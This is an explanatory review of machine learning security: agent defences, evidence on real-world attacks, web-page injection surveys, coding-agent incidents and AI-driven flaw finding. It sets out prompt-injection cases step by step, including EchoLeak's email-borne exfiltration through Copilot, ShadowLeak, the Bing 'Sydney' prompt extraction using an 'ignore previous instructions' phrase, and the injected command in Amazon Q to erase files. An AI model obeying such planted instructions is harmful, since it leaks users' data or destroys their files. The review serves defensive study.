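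Carlini expects developers to rely on such methods in the near term. Companies already assume that any employee can make a mistake or act maliciously, so they have a second person review each code change. He suggests treating models the same way. For example, the software that runs a browsing agent can block it from typing into any field that a web page marks as a password. Nothing the model reads or writes can change that rule. But the rule fails when a site's custom password box lacks the usual mark, and a stricter rule would stop the agent from doing useful work.

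In its request for information, NIST says that agents share some risks with other software, such as flaws in login systems and memory management. But the request concentrates on risks that come from the model itself, including indirect prompt injection, poisoned data and deliberate backdoors. It also covers models that cause harm without any attacker, by pursuing the wrong objective. NIST asked the public whether existing security practices might be unsuitable for agents in some respects.

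Papernot's work helps show where the older methods are insufficient. He considered how each of Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's design principles for secure computer systems would apply to machine learning. One principle is to refuse access unless there is a reason to allow it. Ordinary software can do this by checking a list of permissions, but a model has no list of the inputs it is competent to handle.

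He gives the example of a medical insurer's model that sorts patients into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, or low risk. When it receives the records of someone who is merely nearsighted, it must still choose one of the three, even if it has learned its training data perfectly. The insurer could withhold any prediction made with low confidence, but an attacker can look for inputs that produce high confidence. To apply the old principle properly, engineers need a reliable way to tell when an input is outside what the model can handle, and finding one is a research problem in machine learning.

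Ordinary engineering is the best protection available now, and it makes machine learning security research less urgent for products that can work within tight limits. Products whose value comes from acting on untrusted material still need that research. Some of the engineering, such as CaMeL, also came from ML security researchers.

### Will better models fix the problem?

Language models have improved at almost everything else, so they may also get better at recognising attacks. Carlini says that progress in other areas has been faster than he expected, and that a new idea, perhaps involving models that reason before they answer, could make models robust within a few years. But his median prediction in the interview was that models would stay "roughly as vulnerable as they are now".

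In *Some Lessons*, Carlini suggested that text might be easier to defend than images, because a thousand words from a fixed vocabulary give an attacker far fewer possible inputs than an image's million continuous values. But even if that made a defence possible, he doubted that anyone could tell whether it worked. He could test a defence for an image classifier in two days, but he thought nobody knew how to do the same for a language model.

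He made these predictions before Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences in late 2025. Their results fit his expectation but don't rule out a breakthrough in a later generation of models. The loss model gives a further reason for caution, because people will trust a model with more if it makes fewer mistakes. If developers halve the success rate of attacks and customers respond by giving agents access to accounts worth ten times as much, the expected loss rises fivefold.

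Waiting for better models is also a bet that they will be fully robust, while some research is useful whether or not they are. Carlini makes this point about surrounding a model with several layers of detectors, each of which an attacker has to get past. Companies will have to depend on such layers if full robustness turns out to be impossible, and the detectors will still be useful as a second line of defence if it can be achieved.

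## Do real attackers target machine learning systems?

Attackers have targeted machine learning systems since the first learning spam filters, but for most of that time few used the methods that researchers studied. This is the strongest empirical objection to treating the security of machine learning as urgent. If criminals do well enough by blurring a logo or misspelling a word, companies have little reason to pay for protection against optimised attacks, and researchers may have spent years on a threat that existed mainly in their papers. The record up to about 2023 supports this objection well. Since then, people have planted prompt injections on thousands of web pages, and attackers have begun to turn coding agents against their users, although there are still few confirmed victims.

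### Why criminals rarely compute gradients

The best-known version of the objection comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group of academics and staff of Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

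They then looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which examines pictures of web pages for features such as company logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave 9,174 of them an uncertain score, so a human analyst had to check them. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest simply looked unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

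Phishers used simple tricks on the 100 pages. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20, and left out both the name and the logo on six. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that these attackers probably had not computed gradients, though they admit that only the attackers could say for certain.

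The study drew its sample from pages with uncertain scores, which may have favoured this conclusion. A well-optimised adversarial example would get a confident score of "harmless" and never reach an analyst. The study is therefore strong evidence that attackers use crude tricks with some success, but weaker evidence that nobody used refined ones.

Facebook's spam defences help explain why sophisticated attacks may not be worth the effort. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers, of which the first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour typical of spammers. Only the fourth contains the kind of content classifier that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer normally can't tell which layer blocked him, and may get different responses to the same post. The first layer also stops anyone who sends many test messages in a short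 time, so an attack like Lowd and Meek's, which needed thousands of queries, would probably fail before it reached the classifier.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded on every page. The winners used 320 queries and the fourth-placed team used 9,982, so the winning attack was far more efficient by the usual research measure, the number of queries. But the winners, two specialists from the security company Kaspersky, took until the last day of the six-week contest, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team had automated its queries and probably spent little effort on them. A criminal who has to pay for skilled labour might well prefer the attack with more queries.

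Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point about costs in a public discussion that the paper quotes. He said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them, rather than optimising an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when its detectors already miss many attacks that are more common.

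Of 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% ran their tests on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusions. One in five experimented on a real system.

### Attacking a deployed product from the inside

Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington had reached a similar view two years earlier by attacking deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports that weaknesses often came from the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model fails to reject an invalid input, for instance, the next one has to process data unlike anything it was trained on. Making each model more accurate doesn't fix that kind of flaw.

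Their attacks seldom worked the first time, even when the attacker knew all the software and the model's parameters, so they suggest that a system should stop responding after several suspicious inputs. In video, an object designed to fool a vision model worked in some frames and failed in others, and a system could treat that inconsistency as a sign of attack.

Evtimov and colleagues agreed with Gilmer and colleagues that small-change adversarial examples were not a significant concern in deployed systems, but added that simpler attacks were more probable and "just as hard to defend against". The objection is therefore a reason for researchers to study different attacks, not for companies to think their systems are safe. The attackers in this study were researchers with inside access, so it shows which attacks could work, not which ones criminals had tried.

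### What practitioners have seen

Surveys can uncover attacks that never became public. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). One security analyst said his organisation's main worries were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Only five organisations said they had working knowledge of the subject, and six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to secure their machine learning systems.

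Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, the subject of most research at the time. They suspected that people chose poisoning because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day of its launch in 2016, Tay began posting abusive messages because users had sent it similar ones.

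Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had seen anyone circumvent an AI system. Twenty-four (17.3%) had, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning itself. Six described data breaches, four described conventional attacks such as malware that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

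Not all five cases were clear attacks. Two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The most detailed report described poisoning by insiders. Employees of a partner company, hired to label training data, stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) is a later survey of how much access outsiders have to the systems that companies build. It covers 271 practitioners, who responded between April and July 2023. Only 4.1% worked on a system that gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, but 34.6% worked on one open to black-box evasion. Eight of the 11 published black-box attacks that the researchers examined needed between 100 and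 1,000 queries, and about 29% of the practitioners' systems allowed at least 100 queries.

These figures support the complaint that researchers assume too much access, but they also show that many companies are exposed to some form of attack. The same is true of poisoning. Thirteen of 16 poisoning papers assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, while only 6.6% of practitioners said theirs was open to the public. Yet nearly half the practitioners adapted models that someone else had trained, and an attacker could poison those at the source. The survey provides little evidence about language model products because its researchers didn't invite people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

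Newer evidence from practitioners is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a background in security tended to be more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample is too small to show how common that pattern is, but if it is common, the engineers who know a model best may not be looking for attacks on it. Kumar and colleagues had already found that most security engineers couldn't detect such attacks, so some of the low counts may reflect poor detection.

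### A forecast for 2022

Two sources give different versions of a much-quoted 2020 forecast by the research and advisory firm Gartner. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. The software company BMC quotes the forecast as 30% of all *AI* cyberattacks, a much smaller claim. The first version was badly wrong, given how few cases anyone could find in 2022.

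Nobody can properly check the smaller claim, because nobody has counted all AI cyberattacks. It could also come true without attacks on machine learning becoming common. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, five of the 24 reported circumventions (21%) were attacks on machine learning, or 33% if the nine vague answers are left out. Both figures are close to Gartner's, but they are based on only five incidents, at least two of which may have been accidents.

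Gartner's own survey doesn't settle the matter either. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* reports that 41% of organisations told Gartner they had experienced an AI security incident. Of those incidents, 60% involved an insider compromising data and 27% were malicious attacks on the organisation's AI infrastructure. Neither category separates out the three attacks in the forecast.

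Newer forecasts vary in how easy they are to check. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 a quarter of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025. That prediction has a deadline and a starting figure. In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 over half of successful attacks on agents would exploit prompt injection or weak access controls. This is again a share of an unknown total, so it would be little help to a company estimating its risk of attack.

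### Demonstrations on products in wide use

Language models connected to company data gave attackers more to steal, and in 2025 researchers demonstrated such thefts on major products. The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, which the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and *EchoLeak* (2025) explain how the attack works:

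1. The attacker sends the victim an email containing instructions written for the assistant.
2. Copilot retrieves the email along with other material and follows the instructions.
3. It finds confidential data and encodes it in a web address.
4. A request to that address carries the data to the attacker through a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot's security rules allow.

The EchoLeak attack didn't require the victim to click on anything, and it got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter and a safeguard that removed suspicious links. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers. EchoLeak therefore shows that a serious attack on a widely used product was possible, but it isn't evidence that criminals carried one out.

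ShadowLeak was a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims. But victims might never find out, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that there were none than it would be for a crime that victims notice.

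Lists of AI incidents often mix demonstrations with real attacks. An appendix to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) includes EchoLeak alongside PRSA, a research attack that copied prompts sold at an online shop by using the free example in each listing. It succeeded with 46% of the prompts sampled, at a cost of 1% to 12% of the sale price. The appendix also includes Freysa, a 2024 competition that invited the public to talk an agent into giving away a pool of cryptocurrency. An entrant got the agent to break its one rule, but the agent's owners had set it up to be attacked.

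An earlier case on the list did involve an ordinary product, Microsoft's Bing Chat. In 2023 a user told it to ignore its previous instructions and print the start of its document. The chatbot printed its confidential rules and its internal codename, "Sydney", which Microsoft confirmed were genuine. This was a real attack on a deployed model, though it did little harm.

### Traps on public web pages

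Google searched the public web for prompt injections to find out what people outside research labs are attempting, and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. They first searched for familiar phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches came from articles and papers about prompt injection. The researchers then used Gemini, Google's language model, to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and people checked the remaining cases.

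Much of what remained was harmless or commercial. As a joke, some website owners told AI assistants to change their tone, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. One owner tried to send AI visitors to a page that loads text forever. The researchers also found a few attempts to steal data, which looked like experiments, and some commands that would delete all the files on a user's machine if an agent ran them. They thought these commands were unlikely to work, and they saw little sign of the advanced methods from research published in 2025.

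Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The security company Forcepoint published its own findings from live web pages in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues analysed 1.2 billion web addresses for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page per 100,000 addresses. Most of the injections came from a few templates. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. Some were meant to improve someone's reputation, influence hiring software or protect a site's content from AI crawlers. Site owners who use injections to keep crawlers away are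 defending themselves, so the total overstates the number of attackers.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often the injections worked, in 5,200 experiments on 13 models. Smaller models reading a page as plain text followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of cases, and keeping the page's structure lowered the rate. The adapted attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded over 90% of the time against most defences, so the injections on the web are far weaker than the best that researchers can produce.

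Both studies probably missed the most dangerous attacks. An attacker who wants one company's files would email its assistant, as in EchoLeak, and the email would never appear in an archive of public pages. Google's search for common phrases is also more likely to find a careless attacker than a skilled one.

### Coding agents and their users

The clearest recent incidents involve coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's machine. In July 2025 an intruder inserted a prompt into a released version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent. The prompt instructed the agent to erase the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a mistake in the intruder's code had stopped it from running and that no customers' resources were affected.

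A month later, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. Their malware stole passwords and keys from developers' computers. If it found a coding agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, it also told the agent to search for files worth stealing. The attack had many victims, but it relied only partly on the agents, since the malware was already running on the machine.

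An incident in February 2026 is closer to the attack that researchers had warned about. The developers of Cline, another coding agent, used a language model to sort problem reports, which anyone could post. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an instruction in a report's title could hijack this model and help an attacker obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. About a week after he publicly disclosed the flaw, someone used a stolen credential, apparently obtained in this way, to release an unauthorised version that installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times before Cline's developers withdrew it.

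The users were lucky that OpenClaw is a legitimate program. All three attackers also relied on ordinary weaknesses in how developers build and publish software. Evtimov and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that the most useful flaws were often in the code around the models.

### Why the counts disagree

Three incidents seem few compared with the figures that security companies publish. In a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 2,800 security staff, 99% reported at least one attack on their AI applications and services in the past year (BusinessWorld, *99% of firms report attacks targeting AI apps, services; agentic-first platform urged*, 2026). Gartner (2025) found much lower rates among 302 security leaders, of whom 32% had experienced an attack through an AI application's prompt and 29% an attack on the infrastructure behind generative AI applications. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security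 Readiness Report* (2025), 15% reported a security incident involving generative AI.

Differences in definition may explain much of the gap. A company can count every blocked probe as an attack, but would probably report an incident only if something went wrong. Lakera's incidents also include biased outputs, which can occur without an attacker. Palo Alto Networks and Lakera both sell protection for AI systems, and the Palo Alto report recommends the kind of product the company sells, though this doesn't make the figures false. A survey in which almost everyone answers yes can't help a company judge its own risk.

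The public record probably undercounts attacks. A company that discovers one may keep quiet to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, and one person whom Grosse and colleagues approached in 2022 declined even an anonymous survey, citing confidentiality. The true number of successful attacks probably lies between the few public cases and the vendors' totals, but that range is too wide for a precise estimate.

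### Does the objection still hold?

The objection still holds for the small-change attacks that dominated research on images. None of the recent incidents described here involved such an attack, and an attacker who can succeed by blurring a logo still has little reason to calculate a gradient.

The argument that real attackers don't use the methods researchers study is weaker for prompt injection, by Apruzzese and colleagues' own economic reasoning. They expect criminals to choose the cheapest method that works. For image classifiers, the methods in research papers cost more than the crude alternatives. But a prompt injection can be a single English sentence, so even an unskilled attacker can try the same kind of attack that researchers study. The thousands of examples on the web suggest that many people already have.

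Few of these attempts seem to have done serious harm, partly because attackers had little to gain. Google's researchers say that hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. They expect larger and more sophisticated attacks soon, because newer agents are more capable and attackers can automate more of the work. Google has products to promote in this area, but its reasoning matches the earlier calculation of expected loss, in which damage grows with an agent's authority.

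The three coding agent incidents fit that prediction. They happened within eight months, after developers had given agents permission to run commands or handle material from strangers. They are too few to establish a trend, and conventional attacks such as phishing and stolen passwords remain a more immediate concern for most companies. But researchers are no longer the only people who attack language models, and a company that lets an agent read outside material and run commands should expect attempted attacks.

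## What has machine learning done for security?

Defenders have used machine learning to protect computers for about four decades, with uneven results. Spam filters work well because spam is common and most mistakes do little harm. Detecting intruders on a network has been much harder, because attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber them. Since 2025, language models have had more success finding flaws in software so that developers can repair them. But they now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and attackers can use the same models.

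### Detecting what looks abnormal

Much of the research on detecting intruders goes back to Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning assumed that an intruder uses a computer differently from its usual users. Her system reads the computer's audit records, a log of who did what and when, and builds a statistical profile of each user's normal behaviour. It raises an alarm when new activity doesn't fit the profile.

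One of her tests uses the average of past values and their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary:

raise an alarm if a new value lies outside: average ± d × standard deviation

Suppose a clerk opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If d is 4, the system raises an alarm when she opens more than 80. As long as her habits stay the same, the chance of a false alarm on any given day is at most 1/d², or 6.25%. If her daily counts follow a bell curve, the chance is below one in 10,000.

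Anomaly detection flags unusual behaviour. It needs no list of known attacks, so in principle it can catch a new one, but it also flags harmless behaviour that is unusual, such as a clerk catching up on work after a holiday. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) contrasts it with policy detection, in which designers decide in advance which behaviour is undesirable.

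### Ten thousand alarms, ten of them real

Suppose a network produces one million events a day, and ten of them are attacks. A detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events:

real alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need almost seven days of nonstop work to check one day's alarms.

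Most people expect a detector that is right 99% of the time to give mostly correct alarms. They overlook the base rate, which is how common attacks are in the first place, and this mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson calculated the chance that an alarm is real using Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) ÷ P(alarm)

Here P(alarm) covers both real and false alarms. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, one million audit records a day, and two intrusions a day that leave about ten records each. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusive record could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. At the same false alarm rate but a more realistic detection rate of 70%, only 58% of alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could keep false alarms that rare and still catch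 most intrusions. He thought that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

He acknowledged that his figures were assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. In the first example, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds one real alarm every ten days, while lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% removes 9,000 false alarms every day.

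Spam filtering is easier because the base rate is much higher. If half of a million messages are spam, a filter with the same error rates flags 495,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, so 99% of what it flags is spam. Users can also look through a junk folder themselves.

### Why laboratory success rarely reached operation

By 2010 researchers had published many learning-based intrusion detectors, but network operators used very few of them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Paxson had created Bro, a widely used network monitor, so he knew what operators needed.

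Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at recognising something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal activity and has to treat anything that doesn't match them as suspicious. That works only in a "closed world", where the examples cover everything normal.

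Mistakes are also more serious than in other uses of machine learning. Recommending the wrong book does a shop little harm, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. When a detector flags unusual traffic, the analyst still has to find out whether it is harmful, and the detector's statistics may not help. Normal traffic is also hard to define because traffic varies enormously even when there is no attack.

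Researchers couldn't easily test their detectors either. Companies rarely share real network traffic because it contains private information, so many researchers relied on simulated traffic from 1998 and 1999. Axelsson had already noticed that the developers in one early evaluation had received training data very similar to the test data, so the test couldn't show whether their low false alarm rates would last.

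Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning for this purpose to choose a narrow target and work out what the operator would do with each alarm. The commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied fits this advice, since it handles one type of threat and sends uncertain cases to a person.

### Ten common errors in the research

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues looked for ten errors in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. The papers covered a decade of work on malware, network intrusions, software flaws and other subjects. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper contained at least three of the errors.

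| Error | What goes wrong | Papers at least partly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent the real problem | 90% |
| Data snooping | The model learns from information it wouldn't have in use, such as future malware | 73% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The researchers ignore attacks on the learning system itself | Over 50% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The researchers test only in a laboratory and don't discuss practical limits | Over 50% |
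| Inappropriate performance measures | The researchers report a figure, such as accuracy, that hides important failures | Over 50% |
| Label inaccuracy | Some training examples have the wrong label | At least 17% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut unrelated to the threat | At least 17% |
| Biased parameter selection | The researchers tune settings on the test data | At least 17% |
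| Inappropriate baseline | The researchers don't compare their method with suitable alternatives | At least 17% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The researchers ignore how rare attacks are when they interpret results | At least 17% |

Arp and colleagues showed how much sampling bias can matter by training detectors for malicious Android apps on two data sets. In the first, all 10,000 harmless apps came from Google's app store and all 1,000 malicious ones came from Chinese stores. In the second, both groups came from Google's store. Drebin, a well-known detector, caught 96.4% of the malware in the first set and 84.6% in the second. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned to tell where an app came from.

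The detector's accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 98.0%. With ten harmless apps for every malicious one, a program that called every app harmless would be 91% accurate while detecting no malicious ones.

They found a similar shortcut in research on software flaws. The neural network VulDeePecker learned from nearly 40,000 pieces of code, about a quarter of them labelled as flawed. Some memory buffer sizes seemed to appear only in the flawed pieces or only in the sound ones, and the network used these coincidences to classify code. A simple linear classifier outperformed the network on the same data.

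Arp and colleagues still thought that all 30 papers made valuable contributions. When they surveyed the papers' authors, 49 replied, and all agreed that their own work might contain at least one of the errors. But the papers discussed only 22% of the instances of these errors.

Language models have brought new versions of these errors. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that applied language models to security or studied the models' own security. Every paper had at least one of nine problems. In one experiment, they let 20% of the test data leak into a model's training. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. Code can also be too long for a model's input. About 49% of the flawed functions they examined were longer than 512 tokens, a common limit, so the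 faulty line may be cut from the input of a model with that limit.

### From detecting attacks to finding flaws

The most convincing recent results come from searching software for flaws before anyone exploits them. Finding a new flaw avoids much of the leakage problem, since a model is unlikely to have memorised a flaw that nobody had described. It can also avoid false alarms, because a computer can check some kinds of flaw without an analyst.

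Memory errors, such as buffer overflows, are especially suitable for models to look for because suspected errors can be tested. Engineers can run a program with a checking tool that stops it as soon as it reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. If a model flags a possible flaw, the software around the model can run the program on a test input in isolation, and the tool will report any memory error that occurs. Anyone with the same program and input can repeat the test.

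Suppose a model flags 1,000 possible problems and only one is real, the same proportion as in the intrusion example. A computer could test all 1,000 overnight and discard the 999 false ones, leaving one for a person to examine.

Mechanical checking has limits. A crash proves that a program has a bug, but not that an attacker could use the bug to take control. Many flaws cause no crash. A website that shows one customer another customer's invoices may be doing exactly what its code specifies, so recognising the error requires someone who knows what the website was supposed to do.

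Engineers already used this kind of checking in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. A language model can also read the code and work out which unusual conditions would make it fail. Anthropic reports that one of its Claude models found a flaw that automated tests had reached five million times without detecting it.

### Results that outsiders could check

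DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested automated flaw finding in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software so they would know which ones the competing systems missed. To get credit for a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it. The finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those programmers introduce by accident.

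OpenSSL encrypts a large share of internet traffic. In January 2026, its developers fixed 12 flaws in one release, all of which the security company AISLE had found with an AI system. None had been planted as a test. The result is impressive because experts had examined this code for decades, but the developers rated only one of the 12 flaws as high severity.

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. The company had concentrated on memory errors because they are relatively easy to confirm. A month later it reported that the model had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. The Firefox result is better evidence than the claim of 500 flaws, because Mozilla assessed the reports itself and had to spend time fixing the flaws.

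In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first weeks about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'.

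Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows what had happened to the most serious findings by May 22, 2026.

| High- and critical-severity findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
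| Patched | 75 |

Of the findings that people checked, 90.6% were real, compared with about 0.1% of the alarms in the intrusion example. But only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Six independent security firms did most of the checking, which makes these figures more credible than the model's own count. Anthropic projected that the full set would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws, a projection that assumes the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones.

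Publishing the details of a flaw before a patch exists would help attackers, but without the details readers can't check that the flaw is real. For unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the description. If Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

Most of the other tests concern individual flaws, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tests whether a model can combine many skills to complete a long, multi-step attack. It runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of the institute's ranges from beginning to end. But success in a simulation is weaker evidence of what a model could do on a company's network, where staff may notice the intrusion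 and respond.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws in the table. Anthropic gives three reasons: most of the reports were still within the 90 days that developers conventionally get before publication, some maintainers may have patched flaws without announcing it, and open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

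Poor reports make the problem worse. A person can generate a plausible bug report in minutes, but a maintainer may need hours to find that it is wrong. Even correct reports take time, because someone has to decide how serious each flaw is. Michael Aiello of OpenAI said maintainers can't realistically respond to hundreds of AI-generated reports, according to the Albanian news report *Raportet e sigurisë të krijuara me AI po mbingarkojnë mirëmbajtësit e programeve* (24-ore). Some maintainers have stopped accepting such reports. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a similar warning that AI coding tools add to maintainers' review work while many projects lack reliable funding.

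The maintainers of curl, a file transfer tool built into a great many products, stopped accepting security reports during July 2026 because they needed a rest. They resumed on August 3, according to the Czech-language Centrum.cz report *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*.

One response is to check findings before sending them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial by Microsoft and the code-hosting service GitHub that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Centrum.cz gives the original number as 9,791 and says every report included a proposed fix. The maintainers had resolved 55 of the 99 by November 15. That is a higher proportion than the 14% in Anthropic's table, although the two groups of maintainers were handling different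 flaws and had different amounts of time.

Language models can also write patches, but the errors in them can be hard to see. A patch may close one route to a flaw and leave another open, or break something else. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews the co-author of a study that found that half of AI-generated patches fail. OpenAI reports a better rate for Patch the Planet, its programme for repairing open-source software. According to 24-ore, it had developed and tested 661 patches, and maintainers had accepted 458 of them (69%). The two rates aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI tested its patches and worked with the maintainers before submitting them.

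A patch protects only the people who install it. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) summarises a report by IBM and Red Hat that models a flaw in one shared Java component. IBM and Red Hat estimate that 285,000 business applications might contain it, and that repairing each separately could take 5.7 million hours of engineering work, or 20 hours per application, and cost $712.5 million. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that correcting the original code is a small part of the total work. IBM and Red Hat also cite a study in which half of the flaws in third-party components remained after 358 days.

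Anthropic has responded to this gap by gradually shifting its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

### What attackers gain

Attackers can use the same models to search for flaws, write attack code and run intrusions. The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers pretended to work for a security company and divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually.

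Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The group relied mainly on standard security tools, so it seems to have gained speed and labour more than new techniques. The model also made things up, including login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic is the only source for most of these details, and some security researchers criticised it for publishing too little technical evidence to verify its account.

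AI companies now treat their own models' hacking abilities as a serious danger. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The company's 2025 safety framework defined that level to include models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI limited access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. The designation describes what the model could do and isn't evidence that criminals have used it for such attacks.

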